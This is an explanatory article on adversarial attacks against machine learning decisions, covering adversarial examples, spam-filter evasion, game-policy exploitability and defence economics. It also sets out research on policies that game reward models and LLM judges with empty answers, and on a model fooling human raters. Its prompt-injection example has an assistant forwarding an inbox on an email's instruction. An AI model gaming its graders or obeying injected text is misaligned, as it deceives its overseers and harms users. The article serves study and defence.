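# Adversarial attacks on automated decisions and the system failures they cause

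## What adversarial inputs are and where they can enter an automated decision

An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately shaped to make a machine learning system produce an output its operator does not want. Engineers train such a system by giving an algorithm many labeled examples, such as photographs with the right labels or past payments marked honest or fraudulent. The algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs mostly match the labels. An attacker can then search for inputs that still produce wrong outputs.

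The best-known adversarial inputs are pictures. An image classifier, a program that assigns a photograph to a category, may label a panda correctly, then return another label after an attacker alters the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an "adversarial example" as a natural-looking input made by a small, carefully computed change to a real one. That definition is too narrow for many attacks on decisions, because the purpose behind an input makes it adversarial, whether or not anyone could see the change. As Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) point out in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a malicious program does not need to closely resemble any particular harmless program. The attack works if the detector lets the program through.

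A deployed system usually has several parts, and an attack may target any of them. The perception component turns raw data, such as camera images, into a description of the world, such as a stop sign forty metres ahead. The decision component uses that description to choose an action, such as braking, or a verdict. Sometimes it consists of hand-written rules. If it is learned and picks actions step by step, as in driving or a board game, researchers call it a policy. Engineers can also train one network to go straight from camera image to steering angle. The software then has no boundary between perception and decision, but it still helps to ask which of them went wrong.

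An attack succeeds at the component level when it makes one model's output wrong, regardless of what happens next. A system-level failure occurs when the whole deployed system does the wrong thing in the world, such as running a stop sign or delivering malware. An attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal, which can be at either level. A published rate of 90% could therefore mean that a classifier mislabelled nine photographs in ten or that nine cars in ten failed to stop.

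Part of the gap arises because many decision components work over time in a closed loop, where the system's actions change what it observes next. This differs from a program sorting a fixed folder of photographs, whose outputs don't affect what it sees. A car that misreads a sign at forty metres gets another look at thirty and may recover. It may also drift slightly out of its lane, see the road from an angle that was rare in its training data, and steer worse as a result.

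### A payment that scores too high

A bank might score card payments for fraud using two numbers, called features, that describe each payment. The first could measure how large the amount is compared with the customer's usual spending, and the second how unfamiliar the merchant is. The bank's scorer multiplies the first feature by 2 and the second by 1 (these multipliers are called weights), adds the results, and blocks any payment that scores above 3. A payment with features (1.5, 1) scores 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4, so the bank blocks it.

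The fraudster has to lower the score by 1. This takes a change of 1 in the merchant feature alone or 0.5 in the amount feature alone, but changing both together takes a shorter step. The score falls fastest directly against the weight vector (2, 1), which has length √(2² + 1²) = √5, so a step of length d in that direction lowers the score by d√5. The shortest step that gets the payment through therefore has length 1/√5, about 0.45, and takes the payment to (1.1, 0.8), which scores exactly 3. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) works out the same relation for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. The length of the smallest change that reaches the threshold is the score's distance from the threshold divided by the length of the weight vector.

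Real fraudsters cannot adjust a model's input features at will. *Adversarial classification* (2018) describes how they might instead learn that one huge transaction attracts attention and make smaller ones more often. An attacker who can change an input by a certain amount will normally use all of it to get well past the decision threshold. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, say the main misconception about such attacks is that the attacker stops exactly at the threshold. The smallest successful change measures how sensitive a model is, but it is a poorer guide to how secure the model is.

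With only two features, the fraudster has few options. Suppose instead that the scorer has 1,000 features, each with a weight of size 0.1, some positive and some negative, and the fraudster can move each feature by only 0.01. Moving every feature in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per feature, or 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 in total. This is the same drop as before, but each change is too small to stand out. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general formula. With n features, weights of average size m and a permitted change of ε per feature, the score can shift by εmn, which grows with n even though ε stays fixed.

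The shift is this large because the changes all push the score in the same direction. If the fraudster moved the 1,000 features up or down at random, most of the changes would cancel out and the score would typically shift by about 0.03, a thirtieth as much. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reports this difference for images of handwritten digits. Random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified. Changes about a sixteenth as strong, computed for the particular model, reduced its accuracy to zero. So even harsh tests with random disturbances are weak evidence about what an attacker could do.

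For a linear model the formula is exact. When Goodfellow and colleagues shifted each pixel by a quarter of its range in the worst direction, the error rate of a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. People could still read the digits. It is less clear whether the same formula explains the failures of deep networks, which pass an input through many layers. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks behave almost linearly around any given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption by following the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and counting the separate linear pieces of the network it crossed. The line crossed many pieces, more than lines in random directions did, which is the opposite of what the linear account predicts. Even so, a single step of the attack based on that account made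 one deep network misclassify 87% of a standard set of small colour photographs.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

The fraudster in the payment example was assumed to know the exact weights, control both features and have a single modest aim. A threat model is an explicit statement of such assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Biggio and Roli distinguish attackers by their aims. Some want something harmful to slip past a system that otherwise works normally, some want to make the system useless to its legitimate users, and others want to get private information out of it. What an attacker can change depends on the application. For example, a malware writer can pad a program with code that never runs, but cannot remove the code that does the damage.

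In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internal parameters, such as the bank's 2 and 1. A black-box attacker lacks that access but may still be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. A fraudster could send the bank a series of slightly different payments and infer from the refusals roughly where the threshold lies. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to get past a classifier. They regard black-box attacks as the most practical kind and white-box attacks as mainly a way of testing a system against the worst case. Biggio and Roli observe that even a black-box attacker always knows something about the system, since anybody attacking a classifier of animal pictures knows that it was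 trained on pictures of animals.

An attacker who cannot query the bank at all can train a scorer on similar payments, find out what fools it, and try the same thing on the bank. This is called a transfer attack because it is built against one model and used against another. Szegedy and colleagues found that it worked between networks of different sizes, though much less often than against the original network. Digits altered to fool one small network fooled a larger one 6.6% of the time, and those altered to fool the larger one fooled the smaller 20.3% of the time. Random noise stronger than either alteration fooled neither network.

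All these attacks act on a finished model. Tampering with the data from which a model learns is a different attack, known as poisoning.

### From spam filters to images

Vassilev and colleagues trace the earliest work to 1988, but the subject took shape in 2004 around spam filters, which decide whether to deliver an email or treat it as spam. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the mail filter POPFile, explained at that year's MIT Spam Conference how to beat such a filter. According to a BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself the same message 10,000 times with random words added to each copy. Whenever a copy got through, he used it to train a second, "evil" filter to identify the best words to add.

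In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu thought this took too much effort for a single recipient, though it might be worthwhile against a large group sharing one filter configuration. They tried an easier attack, adding common English words to a very short spam message. When they added 100 such words, the filter SpamBayes classified 943 of 1,000 versions as legitimate mail. When they instead added 100 words drawn at random from a dictionary, it classified none as legitimate, although it was unsure about most of them. A different filter, CRM114, caught every version of both kinds, so an attack that worked on one filter could fail on another.

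Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled the contest as a game in *Adversarial Classification*, the paper that gave the problem its name. Their simulated spammer gained 20 points for each spam message that got through and lost 1 point for each word added, which allowed up to 20 added words per message. The filter used naive Bayes, a statistical method that adds up evidence word by word, much as the bank's scorer adds up features. They tested it on a collection containing 481 spam messages, with the mildest of three penalties for blocking legitimate mail. The filter missed 94 spam messages when the spammer left them unchanged and all 481 when the spammer added words. A filter that calculated the spammer's best move and adjusted for it missed only 93.

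That recovery depended on the generous assumptions that each side knew the other's costs and that the spammer did not realise the filter had adapted. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides take turns, the contest never settled. The filter began to treat the spammer's favourite words as signs of spam, the spammer dropped them, the filter stopped treating them as suspicious, and the spammer went back to them. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, soon objected that no real spammer has perfect knowledge of the filter, and studied how an attacker could learn enough about one to defeat it.

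These early filters were mostly linear, and for some years researchers hoped that more complicated models would resist attacks better. In 2013 the security researchers Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack got 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector. Biggio and Roli explain that the attack suited linear detectors, so its failure revealed little. Attackers who instead followed the gradient, the direction in which a model's score changes fastest, got past nonlinear detectors as well.

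Research on adversarial inputs shifted mainly to images after Szegedy and colleagues published their results at the end of 2013. They were trying to understand what image networks had learned, not to study attackers. They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter its label and, by Biggio and Roli's account, expected the object or its background to change visibly. Instead, the changes were almost invisible. They could produce one for every picture they tried, on every network they studied, and in one demonstration a well-known network labelled each altered picture an ostrich. Pictures also suit this research because pixel values vary smoothly, so an attacker can follow the gradient directly, whereas words in an email can only be added or removed whole. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that research on adversarial robustness was largely about one simplified problem,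 causing a misclassification with a small change, and urged the field to look wider.

### Four routes to a bad outcome

A manipulated system can cause harm in at least four ways, one of which is assigning a wrong label. A defence against one may not prevent the others.

- The system forms a false description of the world and then decides soundly on the basis of it. Stickers lead a car's vision software to report a speed limit sign in place of a stop sign, and the planner, quite properly for a speed limit sign, drives on.
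- The description is correct and the decision is bad. A Go program has the exact position of every stone and still plays into a loss against an opponent who has found its blind spot.
- The system obeys data as an instruction. An assistant summarising a user's email comes across a message that tells it to forward the inbox to a stranger, and does so. This is prompt injection, the placing of text in material a language model reads so as to steer the model, often by passing for an instruction.
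- Harm arises from many systems reacting to one another. In the 2010 Flash Crash, by Hendrycks and colleagues' account, automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements, set up a feedback loop and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the crash as an example of a rare accident. It is evidence that systems can amplify one another's errors, but it does not show whether an attacker could cause such a crash with a manipulated input.

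The bank's scorer can fail in more than one of these ways. A fraudster can falsify the merchant's details, so that the scorer works from a false description of the payment. A fraudster can also split one large purchase into several small ones, which the scorer then scores wrongly even though their descriptions are accurate. Checking merchants' details more carefully would stop the first attack but not the second.

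Researchers found a weakness in image classifiers, but it is unclear how far it extends to decisions such as game moves, driving plans, hiring and the actions of software agents, or when one bad decision causes a larger system to fail. One view is that an opponent can exploit any learned decision-maker, because training leaves weak spots that a determined search will find even where perception is perfect. A second view is that the surrounding systems and the attackers' own costs keep most successful attacks on a component from causing the whole system to fail. A third view is that a system is badly designed if it lets untrusted input direct its actions, however good its models are, and that the remedy is to restrict what such input can trigger.

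## The view that any learned decision-maker can be exploited

The broadest case for this view comes from *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by Adam Gleave and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit. Their best guess was that a moderately resourced attacker could exploit every machine learning system then doing a non-trivial task. They knew of no system that had withstood a well-resourced attack.

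People who hold this view point to the range of systems that attacks have broken. By 2023 researchers had broken image classifiers, language models, programs that analyse networks of connections, robot controllers and Go programs. Go programs have no images to misread, so faulty perception cannot explain all of these failures. All of these systems were trained to lower their average error on collected examples, but an attacker chooses the input and needs only one that fails. If L(x, y) is the model's error on input x when the right answer is y, ordinary training minimises the average of L(x, y). Security depends on the average of max L(x + δ, y), where the maximum is taken over every change δ the attacker can make. A model that does very well on the first measure can still do badly on the second.

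Improving a system does not necessarily close the gap. Gleave and colleagues studied Go because they expected its programs to be unusually hard to exploit, since these programs are built to beat opponents and search many moves ahead. Yet an opponent trained to exploit a program that plays better than any human still beat it. They accept that results in Go may not carry over to other settings. But if great skill did not protect that program, it may not protect systems whose designers had other priorities.

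A long list of successful attacks cannot prove that every system is vulnerable, and there are exceptions. Gleave and colleagues point out that anybody can write an unbeatable noughts-and-crosses program, and they would not be surprised by a poker program with a firm limit on its losses. They also concede that most ordinary software has security holes, but they say it has become much harder to attack over the years, while machine learning systems often remain "alarmingly easy" to exploit.

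In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini gave a reason that learned decision-makers can be exploited. Engineers train a neural network by computing a gradient with respect to its parameters, and an attacker can apply the same calculation to the input to find changes that cause errors. Ordinary programs have no comparable shortcut for finding bugs. Carlini said that about 9,000 papers on the image problem had brought very limited progress. Text may be easier to defend because it offers an attacker fewer possible changes than pixels do, but testers cannot simply follow the gradient in text. Carlini worried that nobody would then know whether a language model that survives testing is secure or the testers did not search well enough.

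### A policy that wins on average and loses every time

Game theory has a measure for this kind of weakness. Take a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Let u(π, b) be the average score of policy π against opponent b, and let v be the score that ideal play guarantees. Then

exploitability(π) = v − min u(π, b),

where the minimum runs over all possible opponents. The opponent that achieves it is the best response to π. *Faster Game Solving via Hyperparameter Schedules* (2024) uses an equivalent formula for a single player's strategy. Ideal play has an exploitability of zero.

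In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, v is 0. Suppose a policy's usual opponents play rock 80% of the time and paper and scissors 10% each. Always playing paper scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 points per game against them. Always playing rock scores 0 and always playing scissors scores −0.7, so training for the best average result will produce a policy that always plays paper. An opponent who always plays scissors then wins every game. The policy's score drops to −1 and its exploitability is 0 − (−1) = 1, the highest value possible in this game.

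A policy that picks each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0, but it also averages 0 against the usual opponents, which is 0.7 points per game less than the policy with the weakness. Gleave and colleagues describe a similar "robustness tax" in image classifiers, where models built to resist attacks tend to be less accurate on ordinary pictures.

Anyone watching rock-paper-scissors would soon notice a player who always chose paper, but in a longer game a weakness can stay hidden. A policy might lose only when the game reaches one strange position, which happens once in 1,000 games against ordinary opponents. It would win 99.9% of those games, yet lose every game to an opponent who could always steer play to that position. In a closed loop, the opponent's moves help determine which positions the policy faces.

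Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for large games. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) puts the limit at around the size of one simplified form of two-player poker, which has roughly 10¹⁴ decision points and for which the calculation is barely feasible. For anything much larger, researchers train an opponent against the fixed policy and see how much it wins. This gives a lower bound on exploitability, so a win proves that the policy has a weakness, but the policy may still be exploitable if the opponent fails to win.

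Even if a winning opponent exists, an attacker may also be unable to find it. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) shows that, in the worst case, learning a best response to an unknown opponent is computationally harder than learning ideal play. This limit is theoretical, and attackers still found a way to beat the Go program.

The formula fits games better than most automated decisions. *Student of Games* (2021) notes that the guarantee behind ideal play means less outside two-player zero-sum games, for instance with more than two players. A hiring system deals with many applicants, most of whom are not trying to defeat it, and there is no agreed v to compare the system's results with. One can still ask how much a determined applicant could gain, but the answer depends on the threat model.

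### Why playing against copies does not fix it

Many game programs learn by self-play, which means training against copies of themselves. In rock-paper-scissors, this may not reduce exploitability at all, even though each copy is trained to take advantage of the other's mistakes. A copy trained to beat "always paper" learns to play scissors. The next version learns rock, and the one after that learns paper again. The program seems to improve steadily because each version beats its predecessor in every game, but every version has an exploitability of 1.

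Strength here is circular, in that A can beat B and B can beat C, yet C can beat A. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) discusses a hopeful theory that such circles matter mainly early in training, and that among very strong players the better one wins. The Go result is evidence against relying on that theory. Copies can also share a blind spot. If neither copy ever plays towards the strange position in the example above, neither practises it, however many games they play.

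Keeping old versions as well as the latest can make self-play less exploitable. An equal mixture of the three rock-paper-scissors versions, for example, cannot be exploited. One family of methods builds up a population of policies, adding a best response to it at each round and working out the best mixture of them all. But the population may need to grow very large before any mixture of it is close to ideal play, as *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) explains. Some self-play algorithms, including those in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, are mathematically guaranteed to approach ideal play. Self-play therefore doesn't have to leave exploitable weaknesses, though avoiding them may be much harder in a game as large as Go.

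### Useful patterns that people do not notice

Game theory explains how a policy can have exploitable weaknesses, but not why trained models have so many or why an attack on one model often works on another. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that models rely on patterns that predict the right answer but that people don't notice and attackers can easily change.

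Their definitions use a label y that is either +1 or −1 and a feature f(x), a number calculated from the input x. The feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input. Ordinary training uses any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took photographs from ten categories and altered each one imperceptibly so that a standard model assigned it to a different, randomly chosen category. They then labelled each photograph with its new category, so a dog altered to register as a cat went into the training set as a cat. To a person, the new set looked mislabelled. A fresh model trained on it still classified 63.3% of unaltered photographs correctly. Guessing would get 10%, and normal training got 95.3%. Some of that accuracy could have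 come from traces of visible features that happened to match the new labels. In a harsher version, they gave each category a fixed replacement instead of a random one, so that anything a person could see in the pictures pointed to the wrong answer. The new model still classified 43.7% correctly.

The invisible alterations therefore carried real information about the categories. This helps explain transfer attacks, because two models trained on similar data tend to pick up the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the mislabelled photographs. The kinds that learned most from the photographs were also fooled most often by attacks built on the original model.

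The definitions are not specific to images, so the same weakness should appear wherever a useful pattern is easy to fake. Suppose half the payments in a bank's fraud-detection data are fraudulent. Let y be +1 for honest payments and −1 for fraudulent ones, and let f be +1 for daytime payments and −1 for night-time ones. If 80% of honest payments are made in the daytime and 80% of fraudulent ones at night, the average of y × f is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the detector will use the time of day. If fraudsters then move all their payments to the daytime, the average for fraudulent payments falls to −1 while the average for honest ones stays at 0.6. The overall average becomes −0.2, so the time of day is now misleading. A hiring model that favours certain phrases would have the same problem. However, Ilyas and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and a policy playing a long game does not learn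 from labelled examples in this way, so the extension to decisions is an inference.

Later researchers have narrowed the claim. Ilyas and colleagues themselves noted that Preetum Nakkiran had built adversarial images that contain no useful pattern for another model to learn. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of trained parameters. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the fragile patterns are small pieces of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are generally useful. According to a summary of the debate in *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), they may be shortcuts that work only under one style of training.

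An attacker can exploit either a blind spot in one model or a fragile pattern in the data. The distinction matters to a defender because the blind spot may disappear when engineers train another model, but the fragile pattern will probably turn up again.

### When one model grades another

Gleave and colleagues worry more about AI systems that help train or check other AI systems than about outsiders attacking a finished system. Developers often cannot have people judge every output during training, so they use a helper model as the judge. If the helper model has exploitable flaws, training may teach the main system to exploit them.

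How long this danger lasts depends on when, if ever, somebody solves the general problem. In 2023, Gleave and colleagues put the chance of a solution before transformative AI (AI that reshapes the world economy) at 20%, the chance of one afterwards at 45%, and the chance that none is ever found at 35%. These figures are personal judgements. They would count the problem as solved if nobody could exploit systems in practice to cause a catastrophe, even if someone could still trick a system into giving up 10% more in a trade. Cryptography is a hopeful precedent, because codebreakers kept winning for decades until designers produced ciphers that have withstood attack since.

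The most common helper is a reward model, which learns to score a language model's answers from pairs of answers that people have compared. In the usual version, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores, so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. The reward model learns to rank answers like those in the pairs, but it gets much less guidance on unusual answers, and training the main system for a higher score can produce many of them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the typical result, in which quality by human standards improves for a while and then often falls, even as the reward model's score keeps rising.

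Gleave and colleagues rated five uses of a helper by how capable the main system would be of exploiting it and how strongly training would push the main system to do so.

| Use of the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward model scores the main system's outputs | Medium | High | High |
| AI systems help people judge work too complex to judge alone | Medium | High | High |
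| The main system copies demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| A model trained by copying consults copies of itself on harder questions | High | Low | Medium |
| A tool inspects or tests the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The ratings are subjective, but the reasoning behind them is fairly clear. Training a system to maximise a helper's score rewards it for finding the helper's mistakes. Training it to copy demonstrations avoids most of that pressure but limits it to roughly human performance. An inspection tool is safer if its results stay out of training. They can still influence training indirectly, because developers who see a model fail a check will probably adjust the training and try again, giving the model several chances to pass for the wrong reasons.

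Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found this problem by accident, as they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a language model to solve problems, with a second model acting as judge by comparing its answers with the correct ones. The training collapsed when the first model stopped solving problems and instead produced short phrases that announced a solution without giving one, which the judge marked as correct.

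They then gave ten such empty answers, some only a punctuation mark or a blank space, to a range of judges. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-72B, the judge from the collapsed run, accepted them 51.4% of the time on average, while a much smaller model from the same family accepted 9.0%. GPT-4o accepted 10.4% and Claude 4 accepted 0.7%. The rates varied widely between judges, and the larger model in the Qwen family was not safer than the smaller one.

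### Can the grader be repaired as it goes?

Critics of the FAR.AI argument reply that a reward model only has to score the current policy's answers correctly, not every conceivable answer. If the policy finds a flaw, the bad answers will show up in the next batch that people review, and their ratings will correct the reward model. Each round of human feedback therefore permits a bit more optimisation. On this view, poor robustness means that developers need more feedback, but the extra amount should fall as larger models learn more from each example.

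Much of this is hard to dispute, but how much feedback is enough remains an open question. Suppose an answer can have any of 20 superficial traits that a reward model wrongly rewards. If one correction per trait is enough, people need to make 20. If every combination of traits needs its own correction, they need to make 2²⁰, or about a million. Gleave and colleagues also warn that a policy may find flaws faster than people can correct them.

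Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated retraining on small language models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They replaced human raters with a much larger reward model and defined its scores as correct. Over four rounds they collected new comparisons of the latest policy's answers, retrained the grader and trained the policy again. With the first grader, a policy trained far enough from its starting point ended up with negative scores from the larger model. By the fourth round this no longer happened, at least when the policy restarted from the original model each time. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained with every method tested.

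When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy instead of restarting, the policy exploited the grader again in the second round and did not recover, and its average score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Correcting the grader was not enough to fix a policy that had already learned from the grader's mistakes. For a similar reason, Gleave and colleagues had suggested rolling the main system back to an earlier checkpoint, so that the grader only has to avoid being exploited in the same way twice.

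Repairs aimed at known flaws have a mixed record. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 empty openings, marked as wrong, to a judge's 160,000 training examples, and judges trained on the expanded set accepted almost none of the ten test answers. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) found that with an ordinary judge, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed on one set of mathematics problems and 3 of 10 on another, while none collapsed with a hardened judge.

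The result was worse in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), where the tasks had no correct answer to check against. They trained a language model as a mental health counsellor, using a reward model built on psychologists' preferences. The counsellor's score on a separate counselling test peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39, while the score the reward model gave it kept rising. Eventually, about 60% of its replies began with the same word. Another model, trained to write stories, ended up using the word "galactic" in almost all of them, whatever the prompt.

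Baldo and colleagues then retrained the counselling grader with about 15,000 extra pairs that showed the tricks they had found. The next policy still exploited it, mostly in new ways. The two graders were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons, at 78.5% and 78.6%, so a standard accuracy check would not have revealed the problem.

This counts strongly against repairing a grader once and trusting it afterwards. It is weaker evidence against the critics, who propose continual correction by people, whereas Baldo and colleagues made a single repair with automatically selected pairs. Their own solution is close to what the critics propose. Every five training steps, another language model looked for new tricks in the policy's answers and wrote penalties for them, leaving the reward model itself unchanged. The counselling score then ended at 3.84. The grader was still exploitable,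 but the other model was correcting its mistakes quickly enough. That model could have blind spots of its own, and the method can catch a trick only after it appears. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a grader and a policy updated together may settle into shared errors unless outside preferences keep them anchored.

The critics also doubt that a fooled grader is dangerous, because a model that answers with empty phrases is useless and its developers will notice. Gleave and colleagues agree that many failures would be minor, such as a self-driving car that circles the block when it sees certain stickers but never crashes. They worry that a main system could end up with harmful aims because its grader rewarded the wrong things. There is some evidence that one bad habit can lead to others. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward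 Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained to game a code grader also became more sycophantic, although nothing had rewarded it for that. Sycophancy does not amount to harmful aims, but it is harder to spot than an empty answer.

Continual correction works only if the people giving feedback can tell good work from bad. They sometimes cannot, even on simple tasks. Gleave and colleagues cite a training process that learned to fool its human judges by only appearing to grasp an object.

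## The view that surrounding systems and attackers' costs limit the danger

Someone can accept that every learned model has exploitable weaknesses and still expect them to cause little serious harm. The engineering argument for this view is that a deployed model is one part of a larger system, and the other parts catch most of its errors. The economic argument is that attackers want money or disruption, and they can usually get either more cheaply than by computing an input that the model will mislabel.

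### How other parts of a system absorb an error

Suppose a car's vision software misreads an altered stop sign in 30% of camera frames, and the car ignores the sign only after five misreadings in a row. If the errors are independent, this happens in 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, of five-frame sequences. Software that tracks objects from frame to frame relies on this effect, and a map that marks the junction adds a separate check. But a sticker on the sign is there in every frame, and a good attack causes correlated errors. Redundancy helps only to the extent that errors are independent, so if the frames all fail together, the rate stays at 30%.

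An attacker is less likely to beat several different kinds of check with one trick. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes four layers that Facebook uses against spam. The first looks for bots and scripts, which also stops an attacker from sending thousands of test posts in a short time. The second checks whether the account is fake or stolen, and the third looks for unusual behaviour, such as posting too fast. Only the fourth examines the content, using the kind of model that researchers usually attack. A blocked spammer normally cannot tell which layer was responsible. Facebook may ban the account, remove the post, set a puzzle or wait, so the spammer learns little from each attempt. This account comes partly from a Meta employee, and it describes the design without measuring how much spam each layer stops.

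People can also act as a layer of defence, because a visitor may notice something odd and close a phishing page (a fake website built to steal passwords) that has got past a detector. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, tested this with 126 people and real pages that had got past part of a commercial detector. They did not tell the participants that the study was about phishing. Most people recognised the crude pages, but the best-made ones fooled most participants, including IT experts.

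Extra components also give an attacker more targets. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an attack on the step that shrinks an image before it reaches the model. Shrinking turns the image into a different one, which the model then labels correctly. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that fooling one component of Gmail's malware scanner can be enough to bypass the whole pipeline.

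### What phishers do to a real detector

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence of real attackers in the records of a security company whose phishing detector compares web pages with those of well-known brands. The detector classifies clear cases automatically and sends uncertain ones to human analysts. In July 2022 it marked 9,174 pages aimed at the 40 most targeted domains as uncertain. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial. Most of the rest were unlike anything in the training data.

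The tricks in the 100 pages were simple, and a page could use more than one. In 25 the phishers changed the style of the company's name, in 23 they blurred the logo, in 20 they cropped it or other parts of the page, and in 16 they left out the company's name. Phishers have used some of these methods for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues found no sign that anyone had computed a gradient, but they admit that they cannot prove no one did, since a calculation and a lucky guess can produce the same blurred logo.

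The sample would also be missing the most successful attacks, because pages that the detector confidently passed as harmless never reached the analysts. The study is good evidence that attackers prefer simple methods, but since a blurred logo is still an adversarial input, it also shows that such methods work against learned models.

Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, wrote that the expensive part for attackers is building a tool that can produce many different attacks with no common feature for a defender to spot. Optimising an adversarial example "is not the expensive part", he wrote in a remark that Apruzzese and colleagues quote.

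Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries it sends to the model, which can mislead because the count leaves out human time. In a 2021 contest, entrants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning team of two finished on the last of the contest's 42 days, while the third-placed entrant, working alone, finished on day 12. The winners had waited to see what their rivals did, so their finishing date exaggerates their effort. Apruzzese and colleagues found that only three of 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 gave a cost in dollars.

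### A printed patch or a bag over the sign

An attacker's expected gain from one attempt is p × V − C, where p is the chance of success, V is the value of success and C is the cost of the attempt. Suppose that making a car run a stop sign is worth $1,000 to somebody. A printed patch costs $495 to design and $5 to print, and makes the whole car fail 7% of the time. Covering the sign with a bag costs $10 and works 90% of the time. The 7% is an assumption, and the other numbers are invented for illustration.

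| Attack | p | C | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch | 7% | $500 | 0.07 × 1,000 − 500 = −$430 |
| Bag over the sign | 90% | $10 | 0.90 × 1,000 − 10 = $890 |
| Each of 1,000 patches from one design | 7% | about $5.50 | 0.07 × 1,000 − 5.50 = $64.50 |
| Bag that people usually remove in time | 5% | $10 | 0.05 × 1,000 − 10 = $40 |

A higher V would not make the patch the better choice, because every extra dollar adds 7 cents to the expected gain from the patch and 90 cents to the expected gain from the bag. The patch is better only in the comparison between the last two rows, where the attacker can reuse the design and people soon notice the crude alternative. Attacks on stop signs rarely meet both conditions. Attacks on software often meet the first, because a working malicious file costs almost nothing to copy.

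### When a robust model is worth its price

Defenders have costs too. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare an ordinary model with a robust one, meaning one built to resist attacks. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, r the share of its inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making it robust. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model makes errors on attacks only as often as on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

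z = rA.

If a standard model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of its inputs, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having. Training the robust model can also take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as training the standard one. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build robust models.

Much depends on the assumption of equal costs, which Raff and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. A borrower who gets a loan by mistake may pay it back, but a fraudster will have moved the money abroad. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, their model gives a break-even point of

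z = krA / (1 − r + kr).

The robust model can lose up to 8.7 percentage points of accuracy and still be worthwhile when k is 10, and about 48 points when k is 100. A bank and a photo-sorting service could therefore face the same rate of attack and rightly make opposite choices about using the robust model. The calculation treats the attack rate, r, as fixed, though attackers will probably try more often once they find a profitable attack.

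Raff and colleagues consider black-box evasion realistic, but they think white-box attacks are impractical in most cases because anyone with that much access has easier options. For example, someone able to alter a hospital's scans undetected could more easily alter the patient's record.

### Eight supposedly real attacks

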